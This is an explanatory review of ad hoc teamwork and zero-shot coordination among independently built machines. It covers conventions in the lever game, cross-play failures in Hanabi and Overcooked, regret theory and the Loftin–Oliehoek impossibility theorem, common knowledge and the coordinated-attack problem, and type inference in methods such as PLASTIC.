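# Coordination between autonomous machines that have never met, and how to verify that they work well together

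## What it means for machines that have never met to work well together

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building a machine that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. It arises wherever robots, vehicles or software agents from different makers have to act together without joint training or an agreed plan. After a large earthquake, several countries may send robots to the same site. Some can lift rubble while others can only sense, and some search faster and accept more risk than others. The robots have to divide the work even though their makers never agreed which robot takes which building or what a given radio message means. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) named the problem and gave rescue robots as an example. A University of Illinois laboratory uses a similar example on its page *Ad Hoc Teaming*, updated in February 2026.

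The 2010 paper challenged AI researchers to create an autonomous agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Until then the problem had seldom come up, because robots ran for short periods and one group usually developed the whole team, so its engineers could adjust the members until they worked well together. In RoboCup, the yearly robot football competition, teams even have "locker room agreements", plans that their designers fix before the match. The paper contrasted this with a pick-up game, in which a good human player joins strangers, sees within minutes how strong they are, and takes a central or supporting role accordingly. It predicted that such encounters would become more common as machines stayed in service longer, because new agents would have to work alongside old ones that nobody could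 easily change.

Stone and colleagues also insisted that, although the subject is teamwork, the task is to build a single agent, which is the only thing the designer controls.

### What the problem assumes

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions about the agent under test, which much of the literature calls the ego agent.

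The ego agent has no prior coordination with its teammates, meaning that it has had no chance to train with them or to agree on roles or a protocol. It may still start with some knowledge, such as a general model of how machines of this kind behave. It also has no control over its teammates. It can influence what a teammate does only as far as the teammate's own program responds to it, and if the teammate can learn, the ego agent cannot change how it learns. Finally, all of the agents share a common objective. They may also have individual aims, like a striker's bonus for scoring goals, provided that these do not conflict with the common objective. However, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of existing work gives the ego agent and its teammates the same reward.

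Zero-shot coordination is the special case in which all agents share the same reward and must do well at their first meeting, without further training. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagined several firms whose autonomous vehicles would meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms cannot compare their finished vehicles beforehand, so the problem is to find a learning method for all of them to adopt. In this version, the partner is only partly a stranger, because it was trained by the same method as the agent it meets. A good result therefore covers a narrow class of partners. Later work, as *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes, also included partners trained by other methods and even people. This brings zero-shot coordination closer to ad hoc teamwork in general.

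Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, object that the 2020 definition is too permissive in another respect. If the firms may share an exact algorithm, they can write an arbitrary tie-breaking rule into it, which amounts to coordinating in advance. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and their version is not straightforward to state formally.

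Both problems differ from the usual setting for machine teams, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which one designer trains all the members together by trial and reward. During training, each member's policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed) adapts to the policies of the others. The team can therefore perform excellently even if its members are nearly useless to other partners.

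### Conventions and the lever game

Hu and colleagues show why with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine have no labels that both players could refer to, so nothing in the game distinguishes one from another.

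Suppose a laboratory trains an agent by self-play, that is, with copies of itself. By chance the copies begin to favour one of the nine good levers. Each copy then gains by pulling it more often, until both pull, say, the fourth lever every time and score a perfect 1.0. A different laboratory repeats the exercise and its agents settle on the seventh. Pairing agents from separate training runs is known as cross-play, and here the cross-play score is zero. Each agent is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine levers, so over many such pairs the two agents match one time in nine and the average payoff is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever, but self-play does not favour it, since 0.9 is less than 1.0.

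"Always pull the fourth lever" is a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any collection of mutually compatible strategies, and allows some conventions to be worth more than others. It compares conventions to languages, where two English speakers can cooperate, as can two French speakers, and a bilingual agent belongs to both groups and can use either language.

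Treutlein and colleagues describe robots on a road that learn by self-play to avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited supply of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, varying only the network architecture and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with partners from their own training run, but only 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one of these mixed pairs, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

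The lever game also illustrates a best response, the policy that earns the most with a given partner. Against an agent that always pulls the fourth lever, the best response is to pull the fourth lever. Against an unknown agent drawn at random from many self-play runs, any of the nine good levers earns 0.11 on average, and the 0.9 lever earns nothing because no self-play agent ever pulls it. So an ad hoc agent trained to suit self-play partners would choose at random among the nine, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, while an agent built for zero-shot coordination would pull the 0.9 lever. Each choice is a best response to the partners that agent was built for, but the two agents would score zero together, so whether an agent is a good partner depends on whom it is paired with.

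Sriraman and colleagues note that an agent that responds well to a whole population may perform worse with one particular member than a specialist would, because it has to adapt to that partner during the task.

### Why a pair fails

A low joint score can come from lack of skill, incompatible conventions or unwillingness to cooperate. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the score alone does not identify the cause.

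Even two copies of the same machine can use conflicting conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of language models to find a way through a maze by talking. Each model saw a map with about half of the cells hidden, and both had to agree on every move. In one conversation between two copies of the model grok-3, the first gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the opening messages didn't reveal the mismatch. The pair lacked grounding, the exchange by which two agents make sure that they mean the same thing by their words and symbols.

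Other failures look like a clash of conventions but are gaps in skill. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example called the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even tells Bob which animal Alice saw, no matter which button she pressed. Bob can always win by checking the parity, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the players did well with their own partners and failed with those from other pairs. Each Bob had learned to respond only to the few bulbs that his own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

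The same group then examined Overcooked, a widely used test in which two simulated cooks share a kitchen. They collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, and had new agents start their practice from those situations. The new agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, so they could not develop a shared convention with other agents. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8, and in Counter Circuit it fell from 104 to 44. Much of the apparent coordination problem was unfamiliarity with ordinary situations. In a third kitchen, Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled but 71 of the 118 points remained, so Gessler and colleagues overstate their results when they say the method nearly closes the gap in all layouts. Some of the remaining gap may be a true clash of conventions.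 *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which tests agents on the newer kitchens, repeats the warning that standard benchmarks can mix up coordination with other difficulties.

Machines may also be unwilling to cooperate, a possibility that assuming a common objective rules out by definition. In practice, machines that meet may have different goals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Two delivery robots that block each other in a doorway because each is waiting for the other have miscoordinated. If one robot blocks the doorway because its owner profits from the other's delay, the robots are in conflict, and better signalling will not help.

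*Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that shared standards and conventions can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict needs a different remedy because it arises from what the agents gain by it. That seems right, but it makes reducing miscoordination sound easier than it is. Davidson and colleagues argue that standards will not suffice for agents from independent developers, because nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation or force one on agents that belong to other parties.

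### What to measure a pair against

Judging whether machines work well together requires a point of comparison, and three are in use. The first is a minimum score. Stone and colleagues use one to decide which teammates are fit to take part in a test. They count an agent as competent if, for every task, some team that includes it reaches the minimum on average. The second is what each machine achieves alone. Davidson and colleagues gave a single model both half-hidden maps before they had two copies work together with one map each, so the solo and joint trials used the same information. The third is the best score possible with the particular partner, which is what a best response to that partner would have earned.

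These yardsticks can give different results. Suppose a rescue service requires a search of eight rooms an hour, and robot A can search ten alone. Robot B is slow, keeps to a fixed route and obstructs the corridor, so A and B together search only nine. That meets the requirement but is worse than A alone. If no way of moving around B would have produced more than nine, A also did as well as any robot could have with that partner. Now replace B with a more agile robot, C. A and C search twelve rooms, which beats both the requirement and A's solo record, but they could have searched sixteen by dividing the floors sensibly. By the third yardstick, A worked perfectly with B but poorly with C, even though A and C searched more rooms.

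The right measure depends on the decision. A rescue service that has to certify an operation wants the minimum, while someone deciding whether to send the second robot at all wants the solo comparison. That comparison is impossible when the task needs two machines, such as pushing a box too heavy for one. The best possible result with a given partner is the fairest measure of A's own contribution, but also the hardest to obtain, since it requires knowing how the partner would have reacted to behaviour that nobody tried. Sriraman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with partners that can follow some conventions but not others. An agent that goes along with whatever its partner is doing may look like an ideal teammate even when the partner could have switched to something better. One can check this by rerunning the partner in a simulation, but usually not with another organisation's robot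 at a disaster site.

### Three things one may want to verify

Saying that machines work well together can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that one machine works well with partners in general, that a particular pair works well together now, or that the pair will continue to do so.

Even good evidence about one machine may not show whether it will work well with a particular partner. The procedure that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 ranks agents by their results over a pool of teammates, and the ranking holds for that pool and that kind of task. In the lever game, an agent that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9 with every partner built on the same principle, so it would never fail in a test pool of such partners, but it scores zero with a self-play agent. Success in a pair is also weak evidence about either member. Two self-play agents have a one in nine chance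 of choosing the same lever and earning 1.0 for as long as they play together, yet each would fail with most other self-play agents.

Developers often have neither kind of evidence. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems are developed and tested in isolation, although they will soon interact with one another. Such tests can reveal a lack of skill, but not which conventions a machine follows with a partner.

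Success now does not guarantee success later either, even if neither machine changes. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round version of the lever game with two levers, in which a match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. Both players choose at random in round one because they have no way to coordinate, and then each sees what the other did. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. If they missed, they choose at random again. Two repeaters average half a point over the game, as do two switchers, but a repeater paired with a switcher averages minus half a point. Whenever a repeater and a switcher match in the first round, they miss in the second, so an observer who approved the pair because of that match would always be wrong.

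Partners may also change, through a software update or because they learn. Many methods for ad hoc teamwork use a set of partner types, which are hypotheses about how a partner chooses its actions, and update the confidence in each type as the partner acts. In their 2022 survey, Mirsky and colleagues report that such methods typically assume a teammate's type is fixed. If a teammate switches to a type that the ego agent has almost ruled out, the ego agent may recognise the change late or not at all. Some methods can detect such switches, but the survey still listed teammates that learn during the interaction as an open problem, because the ego agent must then also account for how they adapt to it.

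## What theory can guarantee about an unknown partner

### A partner that learns in a known way

A partner that learns during the task is easiest to handle when the designer knows exactly how it learns. Stone and Kraus solved such a case in *To Teach or not to Teach?* (2010). An old robot that can no longer be reprogrammed collects aluminium cans from one of two beaches each day. At the start of each month it tries both beaches once, then goes to whichever has the higher average so far. A new robot joins it, and the two take turns. The new robot can also reach a third beach, the richest of the three, and it gets the expected yield of all three from a municipal website. The robots cannot exchange messages, but each can observe where the other went and how many cans it brought back.

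The set-up is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. On its own, the new robot would always visit the richest beach. With a partner, it may do better to visit one of the old robot's beaches, because the old robot includes that trip in its averages and may choose better afterwards. Stone and Kraus call this teaching, and the new robot gives up a trip to the richest beach each time it does it.

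Suppose the richest beach yields 10 cans on average and the old robot's two beaches yield 9 and 5. The old robot has been to each of its beaches once and happened to find 6 cans at the better one and 7 at the poorer one, so it will go to the poorer one next. Each robot has one trip left. If the new robot goes to the richest beach, the pair can expect 10 + 5 = 15 cans. If it goes to the 9-can beach and brings back more than 8, the average there rises above 7 and the old robot switches. When the chance of this is more than one half, the pair can expect more than 16 cans.

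With one round left, the new robot should teach if the loss from teaching is smaller than the chance of changing the old robot's choice multiplied by the gain from the change. Here the loss is 1 can and the gain is 4, so a chance above one in four is enough. Stone and Kraus also proved rules that hold for any number of rounds. The new robot should never visit the poorer of the old robot's beaches. It should not teach if the old robot is about to choose the better beach anyway, or if the old robot has a beach it hasn't tried yet.

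Having more time left doesn't always make teaching more worthwhile. In another of their examples, the old robot's two options are worth 2 and 1 on average, but its records show 3 and 3.4 after one try each. The new robot's best option is worth 2.025. With one round left, teaching has only a 3.6 percent chance of success, but the new robot gives up just 0.025 by trying, so it should teach. With two rounds left, it should leave its partner alone. The old robot will try the worse option and get about 1, which will lower that option's recorded average to about 2.2 and make the old robot switch without help.

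For payoffs that take only certain values, such as success or failure, Stone and Kraus gave an algorithm that finds the best action by working backwards from the last round. In one calculation with 15 rounds to go, teaching was the best action in only 1,300 of the 81,600 situations evaluated. For normally distributed payoffs, they found no efficient way to choose the best action when more than one round remained, and none of the three rules of thumb they tried consistently beat the others.

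Barrett and Stone extended the theory to tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. In *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (2013), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues added the case in which both agents act at the same time and the better-informed one tries to lead the other to the best joint result. The original solution requires the new robot to know the exact payoff distributions, the number of rounds left and its partner's decision rule. In 2010, Stone and colleagues listed removing these assumptions as open problems, along with learners that take into account that they belong to a team.

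### A first move that cannot be undone

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) examines what an agent can achieve when it doesn't know how its partner adapts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, repeat the same game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and her score is her long-run average payoff per round. The first example has the following payoffs:

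| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob may have either of two programs. One plays 1 as long as Alice plays A, but switches to 3 forever if she ever plays B. The other plays 2 as long as Alice plays B, but switches to 3 forever if she ever plays A.

If Alice knew which program she faced, she would earn 2 in every round. Instead she has to guess on the first move, and a wrong guess limits her to 1 from then on, even though she learns which program Bob has as soon as he responds. If she plays A first with probability p and then sticks to her choice, she averages 1 + p against one program and 2 − p against the other. The most she can guarantee against both is an average of 1.5, by tossing a fair coin to choose her first move.

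Loftin and Oliehoek measure this kind of loss with adaptive regret. They compare Alice's results with those of a set of simple strategies, called experts, which in this game are "always A" and "always B". Adaptive regret is the long-run average Alice would have earned by following the best expert from the first round, minus the average she actually earns. The first average accounts for how Bob would have responded to that expert.

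External regret, the more common measure, compares Alice's payoff with what a different action would have earned against the moves Bob actually made, so it ignores how her actions affect his. Suppose Alice opens with A, but Bob's program requires B, so Bob plays 3 forever. Both of her actions then earn 1, so her external regret is zero in the long run. Her adaptive regret is 1, because "always B" would have earned 2. A test based on external regret would not detect that Alice's first move spoiled the partnership.

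### Partners that forgive mistakes

Partners that retaliate for ever may be less unrealistic in a cooperative task than they seem. Loftin and Oliehoek note that a machine might well fall back on a cautious routine if its partner did something unexpected at the start. They then studied partners with whom every mistake can be repaired, and distinguished two degrees of forgiveness.

A partner is flexible if a trial of limited length is enough to estimate what each expert will earn in the long run, whatever has happened before. Each expert has a fixed long-run value, and if Alice follows the expert for s rounds after any history, the expected gap between her average payoff and that value is at most c/s^r, where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4. Alice can then try the experts in turn and keep the best. Loftin and Oliehoek cite a 2003 algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo that is guaranteed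 to bring adaptive regret to zero with any flexible partner.

However, many ordinary learning methods are not flexible. In fictitious play, a classic method, Bob chooses the best reply to the mix of actions that Alice has played so far. Suppose that Bob learns this way in the game above, that he receives the same payoffs as Alice, and that Alice has played A for 1,000 rounds, so Bob is playing action 1. Alice now tries B for 500 rounds. A still makes up two thirds of her record, so Bob keeps playing action 1 and she earns nothing during the trial. Her estimate of B's value is therefore 0. Its long-run value is 2, because if she kept playing B until it outnumbered A, Bob would switch to action 2 and she would earn 2 in every later round. A trial of 1,500 rounds would have revealed the switch, but after a million rounds of A she would need more than a million rounds of B. The necessary length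 grows with the history, so no choice of c and r works for every history.

A partner is open-ended if each expert's long-run average is the same after every possible history. Alice can then always recover from her mistakes, but there is no limit on how long recovery may take. Every flexible partner is also open-ended. Fictitious play is open-ended in fully cooperative games when the experts are fixed actions. Bob's two programs in the first example are not open-ended, since one wrong move lowers an expert's long-run average from 2 to 1.

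### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 4.7, the main result of the paper, shows that no learning algorithm can do as well as the best expert with every open-ended partner. For any N of 3 or more, there is a game with N actions for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every algorithm that Alice could use has some open-ended partner with whom her adaptive regret is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

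Here δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. With δ near zero, the bound is ½ × (1/3)², or about 0.056, for three actions and ½ × (0.8)², or 0.32, for ten. It approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof uses the lever game, repeated forever, with N levers that are all worth 1. With ten levers, Alice averages at most about 0.68 per round with the partner that the proof constructs, while the right fixed choice would earn her 1. The true loss may be greater. The line just before the proof's final simplification gives a loss of 0.083 for three levers and 0.36 for ten.

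The proof depends on whether Alice's algorithm ever stops exploring. Suppose it always eventually settles on one lever. Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. At least one of the ten levers must be one she settles on at most one time in ten, and Bob's program makes that the good lever. Once this random phase ends, he pulls the good lever whenever Alice pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. Alice has usually settled on a different lever, so she matches him only by luck, about one round in ten. She never learns that the good lever would have worked every time, and her regret is at least about 0.8.

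If Alice never settles on a lever, Bob's designer can calculate how long she is likely to stay with one before moving on. The designer makes Bob pull at random for at least that long, then match her lever for as long as she keeps to it. Alice nearly always leaves before he starts matching, so she averages only about 0.1 per round, although any lever would have earned 1 per round if she had stayed with it. Longer trials don't help, because the designer knows her schedule and can make Bob's delay longer too.

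Alice's algorithm might also decide at random whether to settle. Each of the two constructions then works only part of the time, so the theorem's bound, which has to cover this case, is lower than both 0.8 and 0.9.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that for each algorithm, someone who knew it completely could build a partner that defeats it, but not that a single partner could defeat every algorithm. It therefore rules out certifying that a robot will do as well as possible with every forgiving partner. However, two makers who have never heard of each other are unlikely to build a robot and a partner that defeats it by accident, and the theorem does not show how often a robot will fail with the partners it actually meets.

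The result also doesn't depend on Bob's own interests. If he shares Alice's payoffs, the delays that ruin her average payoff ruin his too, and a maker who wanted a useful robot would have no reason to program them. The definition of an open-ended partner is so broad that a robot counts as forgiving even if winning it over would take a year of unbroken commitment.

Assuming endless play makes Alice's task easier in one way, because a long-run average ignores any finite period of mistakes. For a rescue robot with an hour to search a building, every mistake affects the result. But endless play also lets Bob make his delays longer and longer, which he could not do in an hour. The figure of 0.32 therefore cannot be applied to a mission of fixed length.

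If Alice's algorithm decides at random whether to settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out the strategy Bob needs, because the calculation of when she will switch may never finish. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with all computable open-ended partners. They report, however, that most published learning algorithms either always settle or never do, and a computable Bob is enough to make those fail.

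The paper proposes assuming that a partner adapts rationally, and sketches two versions of this assumption. In the first, Bob uses the simplest program among those that do best given what he believes about Alice. If he is sure that she will always play A, a program that always plays 1 earns as much as one that also threatens to retaliate, and it is simpler, so the assumption rules out the threat. If he thinks that "always A" and "always B" are equally likely, it is rational for him to adapt to her. The second version limits how many steps the agents can reason about each other. A partner at the lowest level plays a fixed strategy, one at the next level responds to fixed strategies, and so on up to some maximum. Both assumptions seem reasonable for machines built to be useful, but the paper offers no algorithm with a guarantee under either.

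A later theorem confirms that memory is central to the problem. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied games in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next, and measured performance by policy regret, a close relative of adaptive regret. If the other player has unlimited memory or changes its strategy over time, no method can learn to respond well from a reasonable amount of experience. Even with limited memory and a fixed strategy, learning remains hard if the learner has a very large set of strategies to choose from. Learning becomes feasible if the other player also responds similarly to similar strategies. Total regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as much play reduces the average regret per round to a tenth. This condition is plausible for a vehicle that brakes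 a little harder when another car comes a little closer, but it fails for a machine that waits for an exact password.

### Guarantees that hold for some partners

The older positive results also restrict the partner, though in different ways. In rational learning, which Kalai and Lehrer introduced in 1993, each agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for every strategy the other might be following. It updates these probabilities during play and always chooses the best action given its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that such learning leads to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Bayesian inference over partner types is a related but more practical approach.

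The difficulty is the priors, which the economist John Nachbar also objected to. Loftin and Oliehoek explain that Alice's prior must give some probability to what Bob really believes about her strategy. Her strategy depends on her prior, so her prior must allow for a belief that is partly about that same prior. Bob's prior has the same problem. Two companies that choose their priors separately have no obvious way to satisfy both conditions.

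An equilibrium does not guarantee good teamwork either. Suppose two robots earn 2 each if both use the left lane of a corridor, 1 each if both use the right lane, and nothing if they choose different lanes. Both using the right lane is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone gets nothing, but the pair earns half of what it could.

Targeted learning, which Powers and Shoham proposed in 2004, avoids the problem with priors by guaranteeing less. The designer names a class of partners, and the agent must eventually play as well as possible with any member of it. In a 2005 paper, Powers and Shoham chose partners whose behaviour depends only on the last few moves. This class includes many simple machines, but usually not another targeted learner, whose behaviour may depend on a much longer record. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent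 Systems*, point out that the class generally excludes other adaptive agents.

To rely on a guarantee for a class of partners, one has to know that the partner belongs to that class, and behaviour alone cannot prove it. Even if a partner has reacted only to the last five moves throughout a thousand trials, it may still contain a rule that depends on the whole history and has not yet been triggered. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the partner's code or a commitment by its maker. Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to state such conditions explicitly.

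Loftin and colleagues tried to define a class that includes capable learners. They call an agent socially intelligent if it is consistent and is compatible with agents of its own class. In the stricter of their two versions, consistency means that the agent's external regret stays small with any partner. Compatibility means that two such agents do about as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. In the corridor, that equilibrium would be the left lane. The paper shows how to build such an agent. It follows an agreed convention while its regret stays low. If its regret rises, it switches permanently to a general learning rule that keeps regret small.

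Even so, it is hard to build a single agent that can join any socially intelligent group. Given one such group, a designer can create another whose members begin with an arbitrary sequence of moves that serves as a secret code. If a partner gets its part of the code wrong, the members stop cooperating and pursue only their own payoffs. These agents still satisfy both conditions, but a newcomer cannot know the code.

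Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, calculated how much it helps to watch the group first. In their model, agents have private payoffs and use a code in their opening moves to tell each other what they want. With ten possible actions and a three-move code, the two agents' opening moves can take a million different forms. A newcomer with no recordings of the group guesses its own part correctly one time in a thousand. If it has seen half of the possible openings and all are equally likely, it still fails about half the time. It would need to have seen about 900,000 of them to fail less than 10 percent of the time. This is a worst case, since real conventions are seldom random codes.

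The same paper also shows that the newcomer can manage with far fewer recordings if it doesn't have to imitate the group throughout. It copies the group's behaviour only for an opening period, until the two agents have reached a good joint outcome. It then commits to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner at least as well off as before. A consistent partner will move towards that response because that gives it the best outcome. With two actions, the main factor in the paper's bound on the imitation error is about 4,000 for an opening of five rounds, compared with a 61-digit number for an entire encounter of 100 rounds.

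This guarantee requires the group's members to be both consistent and compatible with one another. If they are consistent but incompatible, even unlimited recordings may not teach a newcomer to cooperate well. If they are compatible but inconsistent, the newcomer has to copy at least one member perfectly, because one wrong move can bring lasting retaliation.

Another drawback of the method is that the recordings must include the private payoffs of the recorded agents, which a competing firm might not disclose. The guarantee also covers the partner's payoff rather than the newcomer's. Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical cooperation, what is good for one will usually be good for the other, but they don't prove it.

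### Agreement over an unreliable channel

Halpern and Moses (1990) showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that machines cannot reach complete agreement by sending messages that may get lost. Such messages cannot create common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Machines that could agree on a plan by talking would not need secret codes or guesses about levers.

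The higher levels can affect what people do. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But the first child doesn't know that the second knows this, because her own forehead may be clean, and then he would see no mud. Their father now tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Each then realises that the other must have seen mud, so both answer yes the second time. If the father had told each child in private, neither could have worked it out.

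The corresponding problem for machines is the coordinated attack. Two generals on separate hills can win only if they attack together, and neither will risk attacking alone. They have no prior plan and communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a proposed time but doesn't know whether it has arrived, and the second has the same problem with his confirmation. Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages adds every level.

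No cleverer exchange would work. If one did, there would be a case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without it, or the sender would be alone. So the generals would also have attacked with one message fewer, which contradicts this being the smallest number. The contradiction is avoided only if they attack with no messages at all, but they had no plan to do so. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* splits the result into two theorems. The first is that the delivery of a message never becomes common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and the second is that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge of the attack.

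Halpern and Moses showed that practical networks cannot achieve common knowledge in the strict sense, because that would require them to guarantee that events happen at exactly the same moment. Yet machines routinely coordinate over such networks. *Common knowledge revisited* addresses this paradox.

Machines can have information in common before they meet. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means because they all belong to the same community, and Halpern and Moses compare this to information that engineers put into processors before connecting them. A published radio standard can likewise give robots from different makers common knowledge, but only of what it covers.

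Many tasks also don't require machines to act at exactly the same time. Halpern and Moses describe weaker, often attainable forms of common knowledge for cases in which everyone has to act eventually, or within a limited time of one another. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) discusses agents that coordinate by acting at set time differences, as when one robot has to let go of a part shortly after another has gripped it. Machines can also safely act as if a fact were common knowledge, even though it isn't, if nothing they ever encounter will contradict that assumption.

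The generals' problem assumes that even a tiny risk of acting alone is unacceptable. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) notes that when the possible losses are finite, a version of common p-belief can replace common knowledge. In its basic form, common p-belief means that everyone considers the fact at least p likely, considers it at least p likely that everyone does so, and so on. For example, two robots might have to lift a beam together using a radio that loses one message in a hundred. The first robot sends the starting time three times and lifts at that time without waiting for a reply. The second lifts if it receives any of the messages. If message losses are independent, the first robot lifts alone about once in a million attempts, which may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a dropped beam. But message losses are often not independent, and a collapsed wall that blocks the signal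 would stop all three messages.

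## Simulation experiments on agents that adapt to strangers

Theory can guarantee good teamwork only with partners that meet stated conditions. Most researchers instead build an agent and test it in simulation. They pair it with partners it did not meet in training, called held-out partners, and count the points the pair scores.

Simulation experiments on agents that adapt to strangers mostly use two games, Hanabi and Overcooked. In Hanabi, the team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places. A hint tells a player which of its cards match one colour or one number. In Overcooked, two cooks fill a pot with three onions, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. They cannot walk through each other, so in a narrow kitchen a badly placed partner can stop all work. Some kitchens require more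 cooperation than others. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone, while in Forced Coordination, one cook can't reach the pots and the other can't reach the onions.

### Inferring the partner's type

An agent can adapt to a stranger by guessing what kind of partner it is. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) develops this approach with PLASTIC, a system that draws on experience with earlier teammates. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) summarises its two forms. A model-based agent learns to predict how each earlier teammate behaves and plans its moves from those predictions. A policy-based agent learns a policy for each earlier teammate and chooses among these policies during play. Both keep a probability for each partner type and update it whenever the partner moves.

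The standard way to update is Bayes' rule, which favours the types most likely to make the observed move. Suppose a robot initially considers its partner equally likely to be a left-keeper, which goes left at each junction with probability 0.9, or a right-keeper, which goes left with probability 0.2. The partner then goes left twice. A left-keeper does this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a right-keeper with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the robot now gives the left-keeper a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95.

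The rule compares the types only with each other, so the robot is just as confident when neither is right. A partner that tosses a coin at every junction goes left twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the robot will then be 95 percent sure that it is a left-keeper. Watching for longer can make the robot more confident in the wrong type. If the partner goes left at 14 of 20 junctions, the odds in favour of the left-keeper rise to more than 5,000 to 1, even though a real left-keeper would go right six or more times in only about one trial in a hundred. To notice the mistake, the robot has to check how well its favoured type predicts the moves, as well as whether it beats the alternative. The mistake does no harm if the best response to the real partner is the same as the best response to a left-keeper.

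Barrett and colleagues used a gentler update because Bayes' rule permanently excludes a type once the partner makes a move that has zero probability under that type. PLASTIC multiplies each type's weight by 1 − η(1 − p), where p is the probability of the observed move under that type and η is a constant of at most one half. With η at one half, two left moves raise the probability of the left-keeper to only 0.71. One surprising move can't eliminate the correct type, but the agent still assumes that the correct type is on its list.

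In tests, PLASTIC played with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in pursuit, a grid game in which predators surround a prey, and with 7 unfamiliar teams in simulated football. Independent developers had written these teammates without designing them to resemble one another, which makes the test unusually close to a real meeting of strangers. The new teammates were still similar enough to earlier ones for PLASTIC to adapt quickly.

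Newer methods have outperformed PLASTIC, at least in Overcooked. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, built their own version of PLASTIC for a small circular kitchen called Coordination Ring. It averaged 19.4 points, compared with 38.3 for their own method and 26.2 for an agent that imitated good players and ignored who its partner was. They suggest that PLASTIC's list contained nothing close enough to the test partners. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one kitchen, and the developers of a competing method implemented PLASTIC.

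### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

An agent that infers types needs experience with earlier partners. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, does not, but it works only if the makers of both machines adopt it. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game without changing its rules or payoffs. In the lever game, swapping any two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not.

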